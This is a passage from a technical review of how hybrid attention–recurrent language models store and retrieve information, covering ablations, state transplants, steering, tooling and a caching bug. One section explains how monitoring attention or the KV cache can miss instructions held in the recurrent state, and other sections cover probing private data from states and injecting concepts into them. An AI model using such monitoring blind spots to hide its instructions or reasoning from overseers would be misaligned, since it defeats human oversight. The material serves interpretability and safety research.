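Lee and colleagues also ran a test that avoids most of these problems. They left every layer in place and blocked only the flow of information from a document to the question about it. In the attention-only condition, they reset the recurrent states at the start of the question. In the recurrent-only condition, they blocked attention from the question back to the document. The questions came from six datasets, with contexts averaging 84,000 tokens.

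Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2 per cent of questions correctly with both the attention and recurrent-state routes open, 20.2 per cent with attention only and 5.1 per cent with the recurrent state only. Some of the 5.1 per cent may be guesses, since one dataset lists the possible answers. The two single-route scores add up to 25.3 per cent, less than the score with both open, so the model needed both routes for at least some questions.

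The type of question also made a difference. With attention only, the model kept 63 per cent of its normal accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document, and 46 per cent when it didn't. It kept 60 per cent on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50 per cent on those that needed several. The recurrent state therefore seems to help more when the model has to rephrase or combine information, although the difference between one and several pieces of evidence is fairly small.

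### Fine-tuning changes the balance

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on question answering. Standard fine-tuning improved its use of attention but not its use of the state. To change this, they added a second loss, computed on the same examples with attention to the document blocked:

L = L_standard + λL_recurrent

With λ = 0.25, training also rewarded the model for answers that relied on the state alone. For comparison, the researchers tried the opposite loss, which blocked the state and left attention open. In both cases, they halved the number of training steps to keep total computation equal.

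| Training | Both routes | Attention only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 30.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Standard | 34.6 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Standard, plus loss with attention blocked | 38.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Standard, plus loss with state blocked | 35.6 | 28.0 | 11.3 |

The added loss raised accuracy through the state from 5.0 to 22.8 per cent, with little loss of accuracy through attention. It helped most with long documents. The normal score rose from 24.4 to 33.7 on NarrativeQA, whose questions cover whole books and film scripts, but fell from 48.6 to 46.9 on DROP, which uses short passages. Nemotron-H-4B's average score also rose, from 31.0 to 36.2.

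The original 5.1 per cent therefore reflected how the model had learned to use its state rather than how much the state could hold. This also means that a map of which layers do what may no longer be accurate after fine-tuning. In a text-based game, standard fine-tuning raised Qwen's success rate from 6 to 52 per cent with attention only, and from 2.5 to 4 per cent with the state only.

### Reading and steering the state directly

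In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a small, noisy sample of the numbers in hybrids' recurrent states. The classifiers could predict private facts in the prompt, rules about how the model should respond, and personal attributes such as the writer's age. They still worked after the conversation had moved on to public topics.

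Fu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They took two conversations that differed only in a private response rule and moved the recurrent matrices from one to the other before the next question, leaving the original KV cache in place. This shifted the model's preference towards the answer that the other conversation's rule called for. The result extends Afendulev and colleagues' findings from languages to more specific rules.

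Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, steered the state of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers. They calculated how small changes to the state affect the final residual stream on average, which gave them a direction in the state for each word. If the model was about to say "Canada", for example, they could push the state towards "Brazil". Editing only the state put the chosen word among the model's top five predictions in 489 of 621 trials. Random edits of the same size did so in at most 17.

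Wang and Reid also inserted a word such as "lightning" into the recurrent state and asked the model what thought they had injected. The model's top prediction was the right word in 93 of 99 trials, compared with none when they inserted it into the residual stream. They supplied the start of the model's reply, "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so this doesn't show that the model would notice the change unprompted. The comparison with the residual stream is also uncertain, because edits to the two have no common scale.

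The edits were much worse at changing the model's reasoning. In one task, replacing "Brazil" with "Mexico" as an unstated intermediate step should have changed the answer to "Spanish". Edits to the state alone produced the intended answer in only 5 of 90 such cases. Strong edits often just made models output the inserted word, so a large effect on the next word is weak evidence that the model can use the edited information normally.

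Young changed one feature of Qwen3.5-4B's style, how often it breaks lines, by strengthening patterns in the recurrent state that were most active at the ends of sentences. Line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening random patterns twice as much raised them to 19.0. The same approach failed to change how often the model capitalised words, apparently because the layer chosen for that test had no pattern that clearly marked proper nouns.

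### What monitoring attention alone would miss

Attention patterns can show which entry a hybrid looks up, but they don't reliably show which instructions it is following. In the mixed-memory test, the model answered in French or German from the same KV cache, depending on the recurrent state. The patterns might still reflect this difference indirectly, since recurrent layers help shape attention's queries.

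Deleting an instruction from the KV cache may not cancel it. When Afendulev and colleagues deleted the cache for the entire context and kept only the recurrent states, Qwen3.5-4B still answered in the requested language 70 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction only to the cache would probably have little effect, since the models almost never used the requested language with the cache alone. To remove an instruction completely, an operator would have to rebuild the recurrent states from a prompt without it.

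Monitoring the residual stream should help because recurrent layers affect the rest of the model through it, but this shows only what those layers read out at the current token. In a purely recurrent model, Wang and Reid found a concept that disappeared from the residual stream for several tokens but could still be read from the state. Monitoring both the stream and the state would be safer, although the evidence so far concerns languages, personas, simple rules and formatting. None of these studies tested whether the state carries deceptive intentions or a tendency to refuse requests.

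Afendulev and colleagues warn that many software implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when they process several tokens at once. The model then behaves as if it had only the KV cache, so it could still recall facts from the conversation but stop following instructions about language or persona. They recommend checking for this by comparing the logits produced with the restored state to those produced with a state of zeros. In one model the largest difference was exactly 0, which showed that the software had ignored the state. When they fed in the query one token at a time, the difference rose to 12.1.

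## Why do studies of hybrids disagree?

Three conclusions about recurrent layers seem to contradict one another. Michalak and Abreu conclude that these layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Zeng and colleagues find that removing just the first recurrent layer lowers retrieval accuracy to 5 per cent or less. *The Key Handoff* reports that some recurrent layers can look up a fact by themselves.

All three findings could hold in a single model. Suppose its first recurrent layer converts tokens into a form that attention can search, attention finds the answer, and a late recurrent layer finds it again, but too weakly to produce it alone. Removing either attention or the first recurrent layer would destroy retrieval, while editing the late layer's state would slightly shift the answer's odds. Each experiment tests a different claim, but "contributes to retrieval" could describe any of these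 claims.

Michalak and Abreu also never removed a recurrent layer. They inferred from the model's failure without attention that these layers contribute nothing. Their results don't conflict with those of *The Key Handoff* on RecurrentGemma-9B, the only model both studies tested, because neither found that its recurrent layers could look up a fact without attention.

### What each intervention can establish

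| Intervention | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a layer's output | Does the model need this output for the task? | What the layer does, and whether a backup hides its role |
| Transplanting a layer's output | Is this output enough to change the answer? | Whether the model normally depends on it |
| Resetting the KV cache or the recurrent states after the context | Which memory carries the information from the context to the question? | Which layers computed the information |
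| Replacing a recurrent state with one that holds a different fact | Can the layer read what it has stored under a key? | How much the normal answer depends on this |

Removing a block tests whether it is necessary, and transplanting its output tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give opposite results. In Qwen3.5-9B, removing the first recurrent block destroys retrieval, but transplanting its output at the last token never changes which value the model gives. Removing the Address block, which is just before the main reader, leaves the answers correct, but a transplant almost always redirects them.

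A layer can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose, for example, that a question asks about ginger, and the Address block adds 10 to ginger's score while other layers add 4. Without the block, ginger still leads by 4, so the model answers correctly. If we replace the block's output with its output from a question about banana, banana scores 10 and ginger 4, so the model looks up the wrong entry.

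A reset shows how a memory affects what the model does, but the memory may contain information the model doesn't use. Afendulev and colleagues make this distinction because, with only the cache, some models could name a language but then failed to use it. Scores after a reset also can't be treated as shares of a total, since Jamba2-3B found 59 per cent of dictionary values with both memories and 77 per cent with only the cache. Its recurrent states apparently interfered.

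Replacing a state gives the most specific evidence about storage if the two states differ in only one respect. *The Key Handoff* swapped two people's places and kept everything else the same. A state from an unrelated prompt would also differ in topic, length and wording, any of which might change the answer.

### Backups and shared work

Later layers can hide the effect of removing an earlier one, as they do for Qwen3.5-9B's Address block. Zeng and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by cutting the model off just after the reader. The shortened model answered 75 per cent of questions correctly with the Address block and 35 per cent without it, so the reader relies on the block even though the full model can work without it.

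Backups can also hide the effect of a transplant. The larger of the two Granite 4.0 hybrids in the study has two readers, each with its own Address block. Transplanting only the earlier block's output moved the first reader's attention to the wrong entry, but changed the answer in 3 to 6 per cent of cases, because the second reader still looked up the correct entry. Transplanting both blocks' outputs changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases.

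Another risk is testing layers one at a time when several share a job. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on the three recurrent layers before the first reader in Qwen3.5-0.8B:

| Intervention on Qwen3.5-0.8B | All three layers | Single layer with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removal | 13% | 90% |
| Answers redirected by a transplant | 99% | 0% |

A researcher who tested only single layers would conclude that none of the three matters much. For this reason, Borobia and colleagues' removal of individual layers from the same model can identify layers the model needs, but it can't show that the others are unimportant.

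Testing whole blocks has the opposite weakness, because it can attribute one layer's effect to several. In the smaller Granite model, the block before the reader spans layers 16 to 24, but transplanting layer 23 alone redirected 93 per cent of answers. Testing both the block and its individual layers therefore makes sense.

### Activations the model would never produce

Setting a layer's output to zero removes the information it carries about the prompt, but it also removes the constant part of the output, which is present on every prompt and which later layers depend on after training. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts keeps this constant part.

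*The Key Handoff* tried both methods on Nemotron-H, at the last token of ordinary two-hop questions:

| Recurrent layers | Fall in accuracy with average outputs | Fall in accuracy with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Five after the last attention layer | 2.5 points | 19.1 points |
| Five earlier layers | 7.6 points | 37.5 points |

Replacing the outputs of the five late layers with zeros makes those layers look nearly eight times as important as replacing them with averages does. Most of that apparent importance probably reflects damage to the model rather than lost information about the question. Averages aren't perfect either, since there may be no prompt that produces the average vector. A safer substitute is the output from a matched prompt that differs only in the fact under test.

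Resetting a memory raises the same problem, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that it could have caused some of the failures they saw. Their mixed-memory test is stronger evidence because neither memory is empty, though the mixture is still unusual.

Results also depend on when heads are removed. Michalak and Abreu removed attention heads from RecurrentGemma-2B either while it wrote the answer only, or while it both read the prompt and wrote the answer. In the answer-only version, retrieval held up until only one head per layer remained. When heads were also removed during reading, the score fell to 20 per cent as soon as removal began. Errors made during reading enter the cached keys and values, which every later token uses. Low scores in this condition could therefore reflect a badly stored prompt rather than an inability to retrieve.

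Jamba scored almost the same in both conditions. Michalak and Abreu suggest that larger models may be less sensitive to removal during reading, but they also mention that Jamba ran without a KV cache. Without one, a model has to reprocess the whole prompt for each new token. Unless the researchers limited the removal to the newest position, their "answer-only" version would also have removed attention while Jamba reread the prompt. This would explain the similar scores, and it would also mean that Jamba's recurrent states were less intact than RecurrentGemma's.

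### Scoring and model size

An intervention can change a model's preferences without changing its top answer. Swapping two places in Nemotron-H's late recurrent states did this, so a study that scored only the top answer would have found almost no effect.

This may reconcile that result with Afendulev and colleagues' finding that models retrieve nothing from the recurrent state alone. They counted an answer as correct only if its first word matched the stored value exactly. A state that made the right value two or three times as likely could still score zero. Nobody seems to have measured the probability of the right value in that experiment.

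Odds can mislead in the other direction, because tripling the probability of a very unlikely answer has no practical effect. Studies should report both measures. It also helps to check how a study defines "accuracy". Michalak and Abreu's needle scores are averages of marks out of five, and an answer that mentions only "Dolores Park" earns half a mark. A score of 20 per cent could come from one perfect answer in five or from a few correct words in every answer.

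Small models trained on one task cause a different kind of disagreement. According to *The Key Handoff*, Arora and colleagues showed that recurrent models recall pairs through components such as Mamba's short convolution, not through the recurrence itself. But in Nemotron-H, replacing the recurrent states changed the lookup even though the convolution buffers stayed the same. The results are compatible if the convolution joins each key to its value and the state then stores the pair, as in Koren and colleagues' simplified layer. In that case, removing the convolution from a small model would stop recall, but this would not show that the state is unimportant.

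Toy models can show what a recurrent layer is able to learn, but they are a poor guide to what it does in a large hybrid that also has attention.

### What the software exposes

Researchers record and edit internal values at named points called hooks. As of April 2026, TransformerLens provides 13 hooks for each Gated DeltaNet layer:

| Value | Hooks | Available during generation? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer's input and output | hook_in, hook_out | Yes |
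| Query, key and value before the short convolution | hook_q_pre_conv, hook_k_pre_conv, hook_v_pre_conv | No |
| Query, key and value after it | hook_q, hook_k, hook_v | No |
| Write strength β, before and after the sigmoid | hook_beta_logit, hook_beta | No |
| Logarithm of the decay α | hook_log_decay | No |
| What each head reads from its state | hook_recurrence_out | No |
| Input to the output gate | hook_gate_input | No |

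The same hooks work for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next, which TransformerLens' *qwen3_next module* describes as having the same hybrid design. The name hook_q is easy to misread because the hook gives the query straight after the learned projection in an attention layer, but after the convolution in a Gated DeltaNet layer.

These hooks allow fairly precise edits. For example, setting β to zero at one token stops the layer from writing or correcting anything there, although the old state still decays. This doesn't remove the token completely, because the convolution has already mixed some of it into the next three positions.

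The limit on generation exists because TransformerLens uses its own version of the layer's code only while the model reads a prompt. During generation, the layer must carry its state from one token to the next, and Hugging Face's original code handles this. To see the other values for an answer, a researcher can generate the answer first, then feed the prompt and answer together as a new prompt. This works for a normal run, but it won't reproduce a run in which the researcher edited the stored state.

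The list has no hook for the recurrent state, but a researcher can rebuild the state from the recorded keys, values and gates after scaling the keys to length 1. To replace the state, the researcher has to edit the model's stored memory and continue running the model from there, and again only the input and output hooks are available.

### A fault that looks like a finding

Continuing from a stored state risks the silent fault that Afendulev and colleagues warn about. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which researchers commonly use to run open-weight models, had such a fault in its Qwen3.5 code. SemanticDiff's *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* explains that the recurrent layers used their stored state only when the model processed one new token at a time. If the model received several at once, they silently started again from a state of zeros.

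The repair made the layers continue from both the stored state and the convolution's buffer. It also added a test that processes a token alone and then as the first of several. The results should match, because later tokens can't affect an earlier one, but in the old code every number in the output differed. Qwen3-Next had the same fault. Olmo Hybrid's code kept the recurrent state but lost the convolution's buffer. *Release v5.7.0* lists the Qwen3.5 repair, and overctrl's *release notes* (2026) date that release to 28 April.

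Many experiments on hybrids follow the pattern that triggers such a fault. The model reads a context, the researcher edits or replaces its memory, and the model then reads a question of several tokens. With the faulty code, the attention layers would still use their cache, but any edit to the recurrent states would be lost without an error message. The researcher could easily conclude that the states contain nothing useful.

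Standard controls may not reveal the problem. Afendulev and colleagues point out that a model given both memories from the same context can appear to work normally, because the cache alone is enough to explain its answers. Feeding in the question one token at a time avoids the fault, as does changing the code to pass on the stored state. Zeng and colleagues and *The Key Handoff* replaced the state with only the final token left to process, so their experiments would not trigger this fault.

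Afendulev and colleagues' check compares the restored state with a state of zeros, but a small difference in logits may be only numerical noise. This is especially likely in mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-Next, where a tiny rounding error can send a token to a different expert, according to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*. It helps to measure the noise first by copying a state back into the run it came from.

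### Testing whether a recurrent layer performs retrieval

The claim that a recurrent layer "performs retrieval" should mean that the layer stores facts from the prompt and looks them up by key. A convincing case would need roughly these tests, in this order:

1. Check that the intervention works. Copying a run's own state back into it should change nothing, and a state of zeros should change the logits. *The Key Handoff* ran similar checks on two hybrids in which it found no lookup by late recurrent layers, which makes those negative results much more credible.
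2. Replace the layer's state with one from a prompt in which only the relevant fact differs. Keep the residual stream entering the layer and the convolution's buffer unchanged. The odds should move towards the new fact.
3. Change a fact that the question doesn't ask about, which should have little effect. Then move the relevant fact to another line, to check that the layer finds it by key and not by position.
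4. Block the lookup and try to restore it. *The Key Handoff* did this in Nemotron-H by inserting the key after the last attention layer, so that only recurrent layers could use it. The lookup measured 0.42 logits. Holding the outputs of layers 42 and 44 at their normal values cut it to 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a neighbouring pair. Outputs from another story with the same key and a different answer restored it to 0.41, while outputs with a different key and the same answer did not restore it.
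5. Measure how much the model normally relies on the layer. Replace its output with an average or matched output, both alone and together with neighbouring layers, and report accuracy as well as odds. If accuracy barely changes, the layer can retrieve facts but the model seldom needs it to.
6. Repeat the tests on new prompts with different wording. In Nemotron-H, the lookup in the fourth test fell from 0.42 to 0.13 logits under a new template, although the pattern of loss and recovery stayed the same.

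## Do findings on one hybrid hold for others, including closed models?

Researchers have traced retrieval in only a few families of hybrids, mainly Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0 and Nemotron. The broad division of work is similar across them, with attention layers doing most of the exact lookups and recurrent layers helping to determine what to look up. But even closely related models differ in which layers do this work, whether those layers have backups, and whether recurrent layers can look up facts on their own.

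### Moving a block between two families

Zeng and colleagues tested whether one hybrid's circuit would work in another. They moved Qwen3.5's Address block, which determines what attention looks up, into Granite 4.0, and Granite's equivalent into Qwen3.5. The two families were trained separately and have different architectures. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet for its recurrent layers and attention in one layer out of four, while IBM's Granite 4.0 uses Mamba-2 and attention in one layer out of ten.

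The two families represent information in different vectors, so the researchers needed a way to translate between them. They recorded pairs of vectors, x from one model and y from the other, and used ridge regression to find the matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Wxᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term rewards accurate translation, and the second keeps the entries of W small. Neither model's own weights changed.

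In the simpler experiment, the two models' prompts contained the same dictionary but different questions. The researchers translated the donor's Address output at the last token and inserted it into the receiver. The receiver then answered the donor's question in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models. Transplants between two prompts within the receiver succeeded in 92 to 100 per cent of cases.

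The harder experiment replaced the receiver's whole block with the donor's. The donor's layers took in translated vectors from the receiver, processed the receiver's text, and passed their results back through another translation. The table shows the receiver's accuracy (%) with the donor's block and with three controls.

| Donor and receiver | Block removed | Linear map instead | Donor block with recurrence zeroed | Donor block |
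|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite 1B | 1 | 24 | 28 | 92 |
| Granite 1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30 | 28 | 28 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B into Granite 7B | 0 | 14 | 18 | 94 |
| Granite 7B into Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | 30 | 21 | 46 |

The linear map processes each token separately, so its low scores show that translation alone can't replace the block. The version with zeroed recurrence keeps the donor's feed-forward networks, and its low scores show that these aren't enough either. In the first three rows, the higher scores clearly depend on the donor's recurrent computation.

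The result in the last row is much weaker. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B cut off after its main reader, where it normally scores 75 per cent. Measured against that score, Granite's blocks recovered only about a quarter of the drop caused by removal. Granite 7B's two Address blocks normally have an attention layer between them, but the researchers ran them one after the other without it. Either block alone did no better than removal.

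These results are good evidence that the blocks have the same function in both families, though they may work differently inside. The task is also easy for the donor, because the key appears only a few tokens before the end of the prompt. Another recurrent block from the same donor might carry the key that far, and the three controls don't test this.

### Moving a memory between model sizes

*Beyond K/V Caches* describes transferring memory between models in the Qwen3.5 family. A smaller model processes a text, fitted maps convert its KV cache, recurrent states and convolution buffers, and the 27-billion-parameter model continues from the converted memory. Averaged over five benchmarks, the larger model kept 89.9 per cent of its normal performance with memory from the 4B model and 94.1 per cent with memory from the 9B model.

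This suggests that the models store compatible information, but the maps also contributed to the result. The researchers trained them partly on the larger model's outputs, so the maps could learn what worked for that model. The benchmarks also cover commonsense, general knowledge and mathematics, so the larger model could answer some questions using what it learned in training.

In a related 4B-to-27B setup, the researchers replaced parts of the converted memory with what the larger model would have computed itself. They then measured how far the larger model's predictions differed from normal, where 0 means no difference.

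| Part replaced with the larger model's own version | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.593 |
| Convolution buffers | 0.618 |
| KV cache | 0.335 |
| Recurrent states | 0.101 |
| KV cache and recurrent states | 0.017 |

Most of the mismatch came from the recurrent states, which suggests they were harder to translate than the cache. Numerical similarity was also a poor guide to whether a state would work. In another test, adjusting the converted states cut their error from 1.01 to 0.28, but the difference in predictions rose from 0.65 to 0.69. Researchers therefore can't tell whether two models use their states alike just by comparing the numbers.

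### A pattern around attention layers

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides broader but less specific evidence. Massive activations are a few entries in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest and appear at particular tokens, often the first. They stay large through most of the middle layers in ordinary transformers, but in hybrids with few attention layers they peak just before each attention layer and shrink in between.

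Su and colleagues found this pattern in 12 released models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with up to 397 billion parameters. They also trained small Gated DeltaNet hybrids, each with a single attention layer, and varied the depth of that layer. The peak always formed just before it, so the placement of attention seems to cause the peak. The peaks also affect performance, since zeroing the four largest values at each attention layer's input lowered average benchmark accuracy by 22 to 64 per cent.

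The pattern shows that very different hybrids organise some of their activity around the attention layers. It doesn't show which facts or requests pass between layers, so it can't confirm that a 397-billion-parameter model has the same retrieval circuit as a small one. Peak height also varied irregularly with model size.

### The circuit spreads out in larger models

Zeng and colleagues repeated their dictionary task on six Qwen3.5 models. All six have three recurrent layers for every attention layer, so comparing them isolates the effect of model size fairly well. The scores appear to be averages over three prompt formats.

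| Model | Attention layers | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 6 | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 6 | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 8 | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 8 | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 16 | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 10 | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the four smaller models, all three main readers depend on one block, because the first reader passes the request on to the others. In the two largest models, different readers depend on different recurrent blocks, so redirecting the answer requires transplanting several blocks together. Transplanting one block at a time worked on the 9B model but would have found nothing in the 27B model.

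Removing the Address blocks gives an even less regular result. The 27B model still answered every question correctly, while the 35B model answered only 34 per cent correctly. The 35B model is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, which places it between the 2B and 4B models by active size, and its score is close to the 2B model's. Backups may therefore depend more on how much of the model is active than on its total size. But one mixture-of-experts model is too little evidence to establish this, especially since it also has fewer layers than the 27B model.

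Tools for studying the state can also work less well on larger models. The patterns that Young's sparse autoencoders learned resembled the actual writes less in larger Qwen3.5 models, with a typical similarity of 0.26 at 0.8B, 0.15 at 4B and 0.09 at 27B. Young attributes the failed replacement test in the 4B model to how the autoencoder was trained, so the failure may reflect a limit of the method rather than a change in how the model stores information.

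### Which hybrids look up facts in their own state

*The Key Handoff* gives the clearest evidence that findings on one hybrid may not hold for others. Its memory swap changes a fact in the recurrent states after the last attention layer. The table shows the factor by which this swap changed the odds in each of the seven hybrids, where 1.0 means no effect.

| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Normal accuracy on the test questions | Change in odds |
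|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | 68% | × 2.7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | 78% | × 1.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | 86% | × 1.5 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 4 | 84% | × 1.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | 86% | × 1.0 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | 94% | × 1.0 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B (variant of the task) | 2 | 68% | × 1.0 |

RecurrentGemma's result is unsurprising because its state has no keys to search. The other six models use Mamba-2, yet two show no effect. Nemotron-H-8B and Nemotron-H-47B come from the same family and have the same number of recurrent layers after the last attention layer, but only the 8B model looks up the fact.

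The two Nemotron-Nano-v2 models are even harder to explain. NVIDIA made the 9B model by pruning the 12B model and training the pruned model to imitate the original. The two are equally accurate on the test questions, but only the 9B model can use its late recurrent states this way. It has twice as many recurrent layers after the last attention layer, which might help, but two other models in the table do the lookup with only four such layers.

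So nobody can yet tell from a hybrid's design whether it will have this second route to a fact. Whether it does may depend on details of training that developers don't plan or measure.

### Small design changes can matter

Similar update rules don't guarantee similar behaviour either. In Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, erasing old content can shrink what the state holds but never enlarge it. *KDA+* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows that erasing can enlarge it in Gated DeltaNet-2, because that design uses a reweighted key, bₜ⊙kₜ, to find the content to erase but makes the change along the original key, kₜ.

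For example, let the current key be (0.6, 0.8) and the erase gate (1, 0), so the reweighted key is (0.6, 0). Suppose the state already holds a value under the key (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the current one. Gated DeltaNet would leave that entry alone. In Gated DeltaNet-2, ignoring decay, the stored key becomes

(0.8, −0.6) − 0.48 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.512, −0.984)

Its length has grown from 1 to about 1.11, although the layer has written nothing new. Such increases can build up over thousands of tokens. When Zhang and colleagues trained Gated DeltaNet-2 models on 64,000-token sequences, 3 of 8 pretraining runs and 4 of 8 post-training runs failed, including some runs of hybrid models. A finding about what Gated DeltaNet keeps in its state is therefore more likely to hold for Kimi Delta Attention than for Gated DeltaNet-2, despite the similar names.

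Changes outside the recurrent layers can also affect whether findings hold. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still has three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer, according to the Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). But its attention is now sparse, and its residual stream has four parallel branches instead of one, so a researcher who transplants the stream would have to copy all four. The model also has a table of vectors for short runs of tokens, which might do some of what the first recurrent block does in Qwen3.5.

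### Designs without a traced circuit

Nobody appears to have published a circuit study of MiniMax's lightning attention, Kimi Linear or Qwen3-Next itself. The indirect evidence differs between them:

- Qwen3-Next uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so the closest model with a traced circuit is probably Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rather than the better-studied 9B model.
- Kimi Linear behaved like the other hybrids when Afendulev and colleagues combined memories from two prompts. It also shows Su and colleagues' peaks before attention layers. But no one seems to have identified which layers form its queries.
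- Lightning attention's update is close to Mamba-2's, so it could plausibly carry a request over a few tokens, but its fixed decay means that it can't choose to keep an important token for longer.

Researchers could now test some much larger hybrids. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's launch post. The weights of its successor are also public (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The main obstacle is the hardware needed to run such a model while recording and editing its activations.

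### How far to expect transfer

One argument for transfer is that only attention layers keep exact entries, so training should push most hybrids towards using those layers for exact lookups. There is some evidence that this reasoning can predict results. *The Key Handoff* studied Nemotron-H and then predicted that Granite-H would also pass attention mainly a key rather than a position. The key's effect in Granite-H was 1.07 logits and the position's was 0.25, close to Nemotron-H's 1.13 and 0.36.

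The argument against generalising from one hybrid is that many arrangements of layers can produce the same behaviour, and training may produce any of them. The two Nemotron-Nano models and the two largest Qwen3.5 models are evidence for this view. Most studies also use short, artificial prompts, on which different models may look more alike than in ordinary use.

These arguments mostly concern different claims. Researchers can reasonably expect attention to do most exact lookups in a new sequential hybrid with full attention in some layers. But they need to measure which blocks matter in each model, and whether removing the blocks that were harmless to remove from Qwen3.5-27B is harmless there too. Parallel hybrids call for even more caution, because in the larger Falcon models the KV cache preserved a persona better than the recurrent state did.

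### Closed models

The experiments described here don't show whether the models behind Claude, GPT or Gemini have recurrent layers, and outsiders have to treat this as unknown unless the developer states its layer design. A model's answers can't settle the question, because poor recall of distant text could come from recurrent layers or from windowed or sparse attention. Findings about recurrent states don't apply to a closed model if it is an ordinary transformer. Even if it is a hybrid, its size and training could make its circuit quite different from those of the open models.

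A laboratory could resolve much of this uncertainty without releasing any weights:

1. It could publish the order and type of the layers, the recurrent update rule, and how far back each attention layer can reach. The Qwen Team has published most of this for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.
2. It could write down what the open models predict before running any tests, so that it couldn't fit an explanation to the results afterwards.
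3. It could remove and transplant groups of recurrent layers, both one at a time and together, in several sizes of the same model. Repeating this after post-training would show whether the circuit had moved.
4. It could combine the KV cache from one prompt with the recurrent states from another, and separately change a single fact in the late recurrent states.

Publishing only the accuracies and the share of answers that changed would be enough to compare the model with open hybrids.
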